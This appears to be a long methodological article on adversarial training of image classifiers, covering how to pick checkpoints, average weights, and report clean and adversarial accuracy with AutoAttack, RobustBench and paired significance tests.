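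The difference may arise because the ResNet-18 had not trained enough on clean images at $M = 1$, and what it learned from them also improved its accuracy under attack. The Wide ResNet already had over 94 percent clean accuracy, so it had less to gain from clean images, and it trained less at 8/255. This explanation is untested. The budget input also makes it easier for both accuracies to rise, because the network can process images differently in the two tests.

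Hou and Liu use $M = 3$ for the ResNet-18 and $M = 2$ for the Wide ResNet in their main CIFAR-10 results. If a developer used either network's value for the other, a different value of $M$ would give higher clean accuracy, higher adversarial accuracy, or both.

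## Which epoch should the reported figures come from?

Most comparisons of training methods give one clean accuracy and one adversarial accuracy per method, both from a single checkpoint. Choosing a different checkpoint can reverse the ranking of the methods. In the label experiments of Dong, Xu and colleagues, co-teaching was 1.4 points behind plain PGD training when each used its best checkpoint, but 5.6 points ahead at the end of training.

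### Plain PGD training, stopped early

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of training, usually the one with the highest adversarial accuracy on images outside the training set. Despite the name, researchers often finish training before choosing the checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES with a reported error rate of 43.4 percent under PGD-20, nearly ten points lower than that of the plain PGD network of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues then trained a plain PGD network with the same architecture as TRADES and kept the checkpoint with the best test result. Its error under the same attack was 42.3 percent, so plain PGD training matched TRADES with no change except the choice of epoch.

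TRADES had also benefited from early stopping. Its paper describes 100 epochs of training, but the released code stops after epoch 76, just after the first learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint after that drop was the best. The TRADES paper therefore compared a TRADES network near its peak with a plain PGD network at 47.0 percent adversarial accuracy, which is close to the 48.6 percent that Rice and colleagues found at the end of plain PGD training.

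Their own, slightly stronger attack raised the error rates at the best checkpoints to 43.2 percent for plain PGD and 45.0 percent for TRADES. Under this attack, the methods differ by 1.8 points at their best checkpoints and 0.8 points at the end of training. Between the best checkpoint and the end, the error rate rises by 8.2 points for plain PGD and 5.6 points for TRADES.

Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy for each method and also found that the two methods performed similarly. On a Wide ResNet, TRADES was 0.9 points ahead under AutoAttack and 2.1 points behind on clean images.

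The choice of epoch also affects how remedies for robust overfitting compare with plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues tested cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. At the end of training, a PreActResNet-18 had 51.2 percent adversarial accuracy with cutout and 50.9 percent with mixup, below the 53.1 percent of plain PGD training with early stopping. At their best checkpoints, cutout reached 53.3 percent and mixup 53.7, against 53.3 for plain PGD. Cutout's best checkpoint had higher clean accuracy than plain PGD's (83.6 percent against 81.8), though this comes from one run of each.

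### Which accuracy should pick the checkpoint?

Selecting by clean accuracy is risky because clean accuracy often keeps rising after adversarial accuracy has started to fall. In the catastrophic overfitting that Pan recorded, this rule would give the collapsed network (80 percent clean accuracy, 11 percent under PGD-10) rather than the one saved just before it (73 and 44 percent). Selecting by adversarial accuracy, or by the sum of the two, would give the earlier network.

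Adversarial accuracy and the sum can also disagree. Here are three checkpoints from an invented run:

| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 101 | 83.0% | **53.0%** | 136.0% |
| Epoch 104 | 85.0% | 52.2% | **137.2%** |
| Epoch 200 | **86.5%** | 46.0% | 132.5% |

Each rule picks a different epoch. To choose between them, suppose that an attacker alters a share $p$ of the images the network will see. Its expected accuracy is then

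$$(1-p)\times\text{clean accuracy} + p\times\text{adversarial accuracy}$$

Selecting by the sum amounts to assuming that $p$ is one half, and selecting by adversarial accuracy amounts to assuming that it is 1. In this example, epoch 104 is the best choice for any $p$ between about 19 and 71 percent. If attacks are rarer, with $p$ below about 19 percent, epoch 200 is better, despite its robust overfitting.

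A developer can also set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, do this for networks that recognise a place by finding the most similar photograph in a database. They choose the epoch

$$e_b = \arg\max_{e:\; C_0 - C_e \le b} S_e$$

where $C_0$ is the clean accuracy before adversarial training, $C_e$ is the clean accuracy at epoch $e$, and $S_e$ is the average accuracy under attacks with two budgets. They fixed the limit $b$ at 5 points before running any experiments.

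With this limit, plain adversarial training had no usable checkpoint on either of the two networks tested, while the proposed method reached 47.3 and 55.3 percent accuracy under attack on validation images. Without the limit, plain training's most robust checkpoint beat the proposed method by 6 to 9 points of accuracy under attack on the test sets, at an attack budget of 4/255, but had about ten points less clean accuracy. Which method is more robust therefore depends on the selection rule. The limit held only on the validation images, and on two test sets that differed strongly from the training data, the proposed method lost up to 24 points of clean accuracy.

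In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues select checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy but compare methods by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. Some runs may therefore have had another checkpoint with a higher mean.

The same problem occurs outside image classification. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) compares two network designs for detecting computer intrusions, with ten trained networks of each. One design had a large advantage when checkpoints were chosen by validation loss, but the averages were much closer when checkpoints were chosen on the test set or when the final checkpoint was used for every network.

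### Choosing without the test set

A test set is meant to estimate accuracy on new images. If researchers use it to choose among 200 checkpoints, the choice depends on the test labels, and the chosen checkpoint's test score tends to be too high. That checkpoint may be slightly better than the others, or it may just suit those particular images, and its score includes both effects. The bias also differs between methods, since a method with a noisier curve or more saved checkpoints is more likely to get a lucky score.

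The remedy is to choose on images that belong to neither the training set nor the test set:

1. Before training, set aside some of the training images as a validation set.
2. After each epoch, attack these images using the current weights, and save the weights if adversarial accuracy is the highest so far.
3. After training, measure both accuracies of the saved checkpoint on the test set.

The validation images must not be used for training. Adversarial accuracy on the training images keeps rising during robust overfitting, so choosing the epoch by that accuracy would select the last one.

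Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose a checkpoint. The checkpoint chosen on these images had an error rate of 46.9 percent under attack on the test set, compared with 46.7 percent for the checkpoint chosen on the test set itself. Clean error was 18.2 percent for both. Choosing on the test set therefore lowered the reported error under attack by only about 0.2 points in this run. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images after each epoch adds about 2 percent to the computation of PGD-10 training.

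An accuracy near 50 percent measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall of eight points, but not to rank neighbouring epochs reliably. Picking an epoch next to the best one does little harm when the curve is smooth.

Choosing an epoch by validation accuracy can fail if the validation attack is too weak. Pan trained a single-step method four times on CIFAR-10, selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. The two runs that didn't collapse averaged 50.67 percent under AutoAttack, but all four averaged 29.1 percent, so the two that collapsed must have averaged about 7.5 percent. Checkpoints from before the collapse were available, but later ones evidently scored higher under PGD-10 even though they were not robust.

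### When the best epoch is a lucky one

Rice and colleagues' run with 500,000 extra images was noisy. Its error rate under attack was 40.2 percent at the best checkpoint and averaged 47.1 percent over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.32 points. Noise this large is enough to explain the gap between the two error rates.

If the error rates of ten checkpoints vary independently around the same average, following a normal distribution, the best of them will be about 1.5 standard deviations below that average. Here that is 6.6 points, and the run had far more than ten checkpoints to choose from. (The calculation is rough, since five epochs give only an approximate standard deviation.)

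Sampling error with 10,000 test images is only about half a point, so most of this noise comes from the weights changing between epochs. The best checkpoint is therefore probably a good network, and a developer who needs only one has good reason to use it, as Rice and colleagues recommend. But its score is a less reliable measure of the training method, because a second run would have different lucky epochs and its best checkpoint might be worse. To compare methods, researchers need the best checkpoints of several runs, or an average over several late epochs.

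### Both accuracies from one checkpoint

If a paper reports the highest clean accuracy and the highest adversarial accuracy of a run, the two may come from different checkpoints. In Pan's collapse, that would give 80 percent clean and 44 percent adversarial accuracy, although neither checkpoint had both. The joint table would also be wrong, because these accuracies imply that the network classifies at least 24 percent of the images correctly in both their clean and adversarial versions, while the collapsed network can do so for at most 11 percent. Rice and colleagues avoid this by taking the clean error from the checkpoint with the lowest adversarial error.

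A paper should report both clean and adversarial accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the last. The best-checkpoint figures are what a developer can get by monitoring validation accuracy, and the last-checkpoint figures are what they get without monitoring. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports both checkpoints, choosing the best on a held-out validation set. Its method BETA-AT, which gives the attack and the training separate objectives, is about as robust as older methods at the best checkpoint and much more robust at the last. Readers need the results from both checkpoints to see this improvement without overrating the method.

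The second pair matters less at small perturbation budgets. Wei and colleagues found a mild fall at 2/255, so the best and last checkpoints should be closer there.

### Averaging the weights

Many recent methods reduce the noise between epochs by keeping a running average of the weights. After each training update, the average $\bar{w}$ moves a little towards the current weights $w$:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w} + (1-\tau)\,w$$

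The result is a single network of the usual size. With a decay $\tau$ of 0.9995, which Pan and Yao use, about 63 percent of the average comes from the last 2,000 updates, or roughly five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. With a decay of 0.999, the same share comes from the last two to three epochs. Swings from one epoch to the next therefore largely cancel out.

Pan and Yao's results for PGD training with and without averaging show how much can depend on this choice:

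| Dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35% | 82.36% | 44.33% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11% | 57.62% | 21.44% | 26.90% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 51.37% | 48.07% | 17.04% | 19.77% |

On CIFAR-10, the difference under AutoAttack is 6.2 points, while the eight strongest single-step methods in the same benchmark are within 1.5 points of each other. Averaging may not explain the whole difference, because the PGD training without averaging may also lack label smoothing. Pan and Yao write that every method uses both, but they list PGD training without averaging as a separate method.

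Averaging weights doesn't replace checkpoint selection. An average over five epochs should still follow a decline that lasts fifty, only with a delay. Pan found such a delay in 11 CIFAR-10 runs with catastrophic overfitting. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights in four runs, and didn't collapse before the end of training in the other seven. Pan and Yao still choose every method's checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, or 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

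Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using stored means and variances. Averaging a network's weights can leave these values outdated. Pan's averaged network did no better than guessing with outdated values, so he recomputed them on 4,096 training images before each measurement.

Comparing an averaged network with an unaveraged one can make the benefit of averaging look like a benefit of a new method. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked images, and returns a running average of the two with a decay of 0.999. The paper reports one pair of accuracies per method. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its method reaches 89.09 percent clean accuracy and 46.07 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 84.32 and 44.37 percent for plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, that baseline is almost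 level with Pan and Yao's unaveraged network and 6.1 points below their averaged one. Averaging is unlikely to explain the gain in clean accuracy, since it lowered clean accuracy in Pan and Yao's results, if it changed it at all, but it might explain the 1.7-point gain under AutoAttack.

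## How should the two accuracies be reported together?

Readers can interpret the two accuracies only if they know which images were tested, which attack was used, and how an undefended network performs on the same test. A table and its caption can include all of this.

### What to state, and why

Both accuracies should be measured on the same images, because otherwise nobody can fill in the joint table. The paper should also give the number of images, because the sampling error depends on it. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, tested CIFAR-10 networks on all 10,000 test images but ImageNet networks on only 1,000. The standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent is about three times as large on the smaller set.

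Papers should state the exact perturbation budget and its norm, because the budget is meaningless without the norm. Some CIFAR-10 papers use a budget of 0.031 of the pixel range, which is 7.9 levels and so slightly easier to withstand than 8/255. Croce and Hein list the networks from those papers separately.

A paper should describe the attack behind its adversarial accuracy in more detail than a name such as "PGD". For PGD, it should give the number of steps, the step size, the number of random restarts and the loss that the attack is designed to increase. A method's rank can also depend on which attack is used. In a comparison of eight training methods in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2024), CAT has the highest accuracy under PGD, 73.38 percent, and the lowest under AutoAttack, 34.78 percent.

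The choice of loss matters because an attack with a poorly chosen loss can fail no matter how many steps it takes. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30 percent clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67 percent under an attack that used cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It was 41.16 percent under an attack that targeted nine wrong classes in turn and used a loss unaffected by the scale of the class scores. The cross-entropy attack was weak because the network's scores were so far apart that the gradient of the loss was almost zero everywhere. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes no prediction, but it made a cross-entropy attack much more effective.

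Papers should also report what the attacker knows. Levi and Kontorovich's method, DBAT, gives attacked images ten extra classes during training and merges these with the ordinary ten at prediction time. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 50.31 percent if the attacker knows only the weights, 47.82 percent if the attacker also knows that the classes are merged but has to guess how, and 40.08 percent if the attacker knows exactly how. The last figure is the one to compare with the accuracies of other networks tested under full access.

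An undefended baseline shows what the robustness cost. *VanillaBench* points out that 84 percent clean accuracy could mean a loss of 2 points or 10, depending on what an ordinary network achieves. The choice of baseline matters too. The CIFAR-10 models it lists for a budget of 8/255 average 12.0 points below the best ordinary model, but only 7.9 points below an ordinary model of the same architecture, where a published accuracy exists for one. On ImageNet, the same-architecture gap averages 8.5 points and ranges from 20.5 points below the ordinary model to 0.4 above it. (One figure caption gives 8.5 to 20 points as the range, but the paper's table shows that 8.5 is the mean.)

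*VanillaBench* used a related architecture for about half of its comparisons because it found no published accuracy for the exact one. Authors can avoid this by training an ordinary network themselves, with the same architecture, data and schedule. They can also use that network to check the attack, since a working multi-step attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 should reduce the network's accuracy to about zero, as it does in Levi and Kontorovich's comparison.

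The best-known guide to such evaluations is the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. They recommend a precise threat model, specifying what the attacker knows and may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, gives the example of an attacker who has full access to the network and may make changes with an $\ell_2$ norm below 1.5. Carlini and colleagues also recommend reporting clean accuracy and the attack settings, using a varied set of attacks, and plotting success rate against budget.

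Completing the checklist doesn't make an evaluation sound. Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, while the network of Mądry and colleagues doesn't satisfy them all. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the list item by item, mostly in a line each, but readers still have to look elsewhere in the paper for the settings and results. The checklist describes common flaws as of 18 February 2019, and Carlini and colleagues planned to post revisions in an online repository.

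### What AutoAttack and RobustBench fix

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness, so they designed a test with no settings to choose. AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

1. PGD with automatic step sizes, using cross-entropy.
2. The same algorithm with the loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
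3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, not its gradients.

The first three attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack can query the network up to 5,000 times per image. Because these settings are fixed, a caption needs only the phrase "standard AutoAttack", the norm, the perturbation budget and the images used.

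AutoAttack runs only on images that the network classifies correctly when clean. Croce and Hein define an adversarial example as a change to such an image, and in RobustBench each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The published results fit this description. On one network, FAB found no adversarial examples, so the accuracy under FAB equaled the clean accuracy of 79.28 percent. The joint table's "right only when attacked" row is therefore empty, and the two accuracies are enough to fill in the rest.

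RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, also fixes the budgets. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves and mark networks trained on extra data. They exclude networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, that make random predictions, or that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. These designs often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust.

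AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test. It lowered the published accuracy in 48 of 49 cases, by more than 10 points in 13, but it can also miss errors. One network had a published accuracy of 52.4 percent and an AutoAttack accuracy of 18.50 percent. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40 percent. Square Attack had already broken many images that the gradient-based attacks missed, despite using less information, which suggested that the AutoAttack accuracy was too high. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks.

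Unusual defences need an attack designed for them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defences, each built after studying the defence's paper and code to work out how it might fail. RobustBench accepts results from such attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), each entry has both an AutoAttack accuracy and a best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has achieved. The best known accuracy is the tighter bound on robustness, but the AutoAttack accuracy is better for comparing networks because it comes from the same test for every network.

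The leaderboard is also out of date. According to *VanillaBench*, in July 2026 it listed 186 models in four categories, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed at 8/255 had 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent under AutoAttack. A new method that beats this model does not necessarily beat the best model of 2026.

### A model results table

The most useful addition to the two accuracies is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under attack, correctly only when clean, and incorrectly when clean. For the CIFAR-10 model above, these shares are 75.3, 18.3 and 6.4 percent. If the model classifies some images correctly only under attack, the paper should instead give the counts for all four combinations of correct and incorrect results on clean and attacked images.

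Here is a model table with invented results:

| Training, checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Right only when clean | Wrong when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, last | 95.0 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| PGD-10, best | 85.0 (0.2) | 55.0 (0.2) | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| PGD-10, last | 86.0 (0.2) | 48.0 (0.3) | 38.0 | 14.0 |

> The table shows results in percent for a ResNet-18 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly both when clean and under standard AutoAttack, which has full access to the weights and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The last three columns add up to 100. Clean and adversarial accuracy can add up to more than 100 because an image classified correctly in both versions counts towards both. Entries are means over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. All runs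 use the same data and schedule. PGD-10 training uses a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images.

### Expected accuracy at a given attack rate

Expected accuracy, which served above to choose between checkpoints, also works for comparing networks. If a network has clean accuracy $C$ and adversarial accuracy $A$, and an attacker alters a randomly chosen share $q$ of its images, the expected accuracy is

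$$(1-q)\,C + q\,A = C - q\,(C-A)$$

Each additional percent of images attacked therefore lowers expected accuracy by one percent of the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy. If 10 percent of the images are attacked, a network with 85 percent clean and 55 percent adversarial accuracy has an expected accuracy of 82 percent, while a network with 70 percent on both has 70 percent. The two networks are equal at $q$ = 50 percent, and above that the second is better.

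The formula assumes that the attacker chooses images at random. An attacker who can run the attack in advance would alter only images on which it succeeds. For the first network, these are the 30 percent of images that it classifies correctly only when they are clean. Its accuracy therefore falls by one point for every percent of images altered, until all of these images have been altered. At an attack rate of 10 percent, its accuracy is 75 percent instead of the 82 percent the formula gives, and the second network is already better above a rate of 15 percent.

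### Do single-number scores help?

The sum of the two accuracies is 140 for both networks, so it can't separate them. Their harmonic means differ:

$$H = \frac{2CA}{C+A}$$

This gives 66.8 for the first network and 70 for the second, because the harmonic mean penalises a gap between the two accuracies.

*Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) proposes another score, F1-robust. It is modelled on the F1 score, which combines two measures of how well a classifier finds the members of a class:

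$$F = \frac{T}{T + \tfrac12\,(W_{\text{adv}} + W_{\text{clean}})}$$

Here $T$ is the number of attacked images that the network gets right, $W_{\text{adv}}$ the number of attacked images it gets wrong, and $W_{\text{clean}}$ the number of clean images it gets wrong. When both accuracies come from the same number of images, this simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2A}{2 + A - C}$$

The paper describes the score as an F1 score between robustness and natural accuracy, but it isn't their harmonic mean. The first network's score is 0.647, while the harmonic mean is 0.668.

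Each score contains a hidden assumption about how often attacks occur. In the expected accuracy, a point of adversarial accuracy is worth $q/(1-q)$ points of clean accuracy. Taking derivatives of the other scores gives the exchange rate that each one uses, which can be converted into an attack rate:

$$q_{\text{sum}} = \frac12 \qquad q_H = \frac{C^2}{C^2 + A^2} \qquad q_F = \frac{2-C}{2-C+A}$$

| Score | Value at 85/55 | Value at 70/70 | Implied attack rate at 85/55 | Implied attack rate at 70/70 |
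|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sum | 70.0 | 70.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Harmonic mean | 66.8 | 70.0 | 70% | 50% |
| F1-robust (× 100) | 64.7 | 70.0 | 68% | 65% |

The harmonic mean and F1-robust imply an attack rate that varies with the network's accuracies, but the actual rate depends on where the network is used. F1-robust never implies a rate below 50 percent. Few applications are likely to have half their images attacked, so all three scores probably give adversarial accuracy too much weight for ordinary use.

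Two methods can have nearly the same F1-robust score but differ in both clean and adversarial accuracy. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* reports a score of 0.660 for one version of its method and 0.659 for TRADES. Its method has 4.7 points more clean accuracy and 2.3 points less accuracy under PGD-20, so it has higher expected accuracy when fewer than about 67 percent of images are attacked.

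A single score can also mislead if the attack used to measure adversarial accuracy is weak. Levi and Kontorovich rank seven methods by F1-robust, evidently using PGD accuracies, and DBAT comes first with 0.710. With the AutoAttack accuracies from the same paper, DBAT scores 0.55, the lowest of the seven, while plain adversarial training scores 0.62.

Hou and Liu instead average accuracy over budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. This amounts to assuming that 80 percent of images are attacked and that each non-zero budget is equally common. A ResNet-18 trained with budgets drawn at random from these values averages 71.23 percent, compared with 69.79 percent for a network trained at 8/255, although it is 3.9 points less accurate at 8/255.

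*VanillaBench* gives no combined score because combining the two accuracies loses information. If a decision needs a single number, the expected accuracy at a stated attack rate is the easiest to defend, since readers who expect a different rate can recalculate it from the two accuracies.

### Sampling error and variation between runs

An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ randomly drawn images has a standard error of

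$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

| Accuracy | Standard error, 10,000 images | Standard error, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 55% | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. If a network has an adversarial accuracy of 55 percent on 1,000 images, its true accuracy against that attack could therefore be from about 52 to 58 percent.

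Training the same network again with a different random seed changes the result, because the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images and the random starts of the attack. In *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, three runs per method had standard deviations below 0.2 points. Other methods vary far more. The single-step method ELLE, for example, had a standard deviation of 25 points in AutoAttack accuracy. When one run collapses, the average is misleading, so the paper should list every run.

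The standard deviation between runs doesn't include the sampling error, because all the runs use the same test images. An accuracy reported as "55.0 ± 0.2" over five runs can still differ from the accuracy on new images by half a point or more. Captions should specify whether the number after the ± is a standard deviation between runs, a standard error or a confidence interval.

The attack's random starts also add variation. Levi and Kontorovich repeated PGD-20 and AutoAttack with five random restarts and found standard deviations within 0.2 points. Averaging over restarts measures how much the result depends on chance. To get the tightest bound on robust accuracy, a paper should instead count an image as broken if any restart breaks it.

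### A paired test for two networks

Suppose two networks have adversarial accuracies of 55.0 and 54.2 percent on the same 10,000 images. If the results came from two separate sets of images, the difference of 0.8 points would have a standard error of 0.7 points and could easily be due to chance. But most images are easy for both networks or hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. A paired test uses only the images on which the networks disagree.

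Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first network gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. If the networks were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. Each would then add +1 or −1 to $b - c$ at random, which gives $b - c$ a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

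Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be chance. (This is McNemar's test. When there are only a few disagreements, the exact binomial probability is better.)

| Disagreements | Only first right | Only second right | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 340 | 260 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 1,040 | 960 | 1.8 |

Both rows have a difference of 80 images, but only the first is convincing evidence. The accuracies alone can't show which row applies, so papers should give $b$ and $c$ or release the result for each image. In Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 runs, 10.2 percent of images were lost and 3.3 percent were gained, or 1,020 and 330 of 10,000 images. That gives a $z$ of about 19, so sampling error can't explain the late fall.

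The paired test compares two particular networks, so comparing the methods that trained them requires several runs of each method. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.16. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the difference must be at least about 0.45 points to be significant at the 5 percent level in a t-test. Many of the gains that recent papers claim are smaller than that.

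### Accuracy over epochs

A plot of training should show clean and adversarial accuracy on the same vertical axis, from 0 to 100 percent, for both training images and held-out images. The plot needs the adversarial curve on training images because robust overfitting appears as a growing gap between that curve and the held-out adversarial curve. Vertical lines can mark the learning-rate drops and the chosen checkpoint.

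Running AutoAttack after every epoch usually takes too much compute. PGD-10 on 1,000 fixed images is enough to show the shape of the curve, with AutoAttack run on all test images for the best and last checkpoints. The caption should state which attack and images were used for each, because the PGD-10 curve will usually lie above the AutoAttack results. The standard error of 1.6 points overstates the uncertainty in changes between epochs, because every epoch uses the same images, as in a paired test. If training uses a single-step attack, the curve should still be measured with a multi-step one, because accuracy against the single-step attack may rise just as robustness collapses.

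If the evaluation counts images that are wrong when clean as wrong under attack, the plot also shows the three-part split. The height of the adversarial curve is the share of images that are right both clean and under attack, the gap between the two curves is the share that are right only when clean, and the gap between the clean curve and 100 is the share that are wrong when clean. Shading these three bands shows why the two accuracies needn't add up to 100. When the curves are noisy, the raw values should remain visible behind any smoothed line, since the "best" checkpoint corresponds to a single raw value.

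### Accuracy against budget

A second plot should show how accuracy falls as the test budget grows. The curve starts at a budget of zero, where it equals clean accuracy, so one line contains both figures. These are the results of Hou and Liu for three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20:

| Test budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 91.11% | 84.07% |
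| 1/255 | 57.86% | 85.81% | 80.27% |
| 2/255 | 8.94% | 79.28% | 75.82% |
| 4/255 | 0.14% | 61.39% | 65.71% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 28.68% | 43.10% |

The lines for the two robust networks cross at a budget of about 3/255. A table with only clean accuracy and accuracy at 8/255 would not show that the network trained at 2/255 is also more accurate under weak attacks. The horizontal axis should be to scale, since these budgets are not evenly spaced.

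The plot also helps to check the attack. Robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so a rising section means the attack has missed adversarial examples. At very large budgets, accuracy should fall to about zero, because the attacker can change the image almost at will. A curve that levels off well above zero suggests that the attack is failing. Hou and Liu's results stop at 8/255, where the most robust of the three networks still has 43.10 percent accuracy. Testing a few larger budgets would have shown whether PGD-20 can bring that accuracy down to zero.
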